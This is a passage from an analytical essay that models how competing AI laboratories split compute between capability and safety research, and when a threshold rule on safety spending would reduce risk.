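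Under Gan's equations, moving five percentage points of compute from capability research to safety delays the finish by about 18 days and lowers a laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 33.3 to 32.3 percent. Taking the compute from customers instead leaves the chance unchanged, while holding back for three months lowers it to 28.5 percent. A laboratory might therefore sincerely increase its safety share and still refuse to wait for a three-month test. Its response curve would then flatten once its researchers had finished the work that fits between releases.

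### A threshold within or beyond reach

In all these models, competing companies in some cases take more risk than they would if they decided together. Whether a government needs to intervene, and how strongly, depends on the curve of returns to safety research.

Suppose that safety research at the three laboratories from the start of this section has a threshold. A laboratory that gives safety at least a certain share of its compute removes its whole third of the hazard, and one that gives less removes none. If the threshold is 20 percent, each laboratory will meet it without a rule, because removing a third of the hazard is worth more to it than the capability and the chance of winning that it gives up. Competition then does no harm, whereas on the smooth curve with b = 1/2 it cut the safety share by two thirds.

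Laboratories acting alone reach the safety threshold only if it is at most about a third of their compute, but acting together they would reach it at up to 94 percent. If the threshold is 50 percent, each laboratory on its own spends nothing on safety and the risk stays at 75 percent. A rule requiring them to spend 50 percent on safety would eliminate that risk, while a rule requiring 30 percent would take compute from all three laboratories without reducing the risk.
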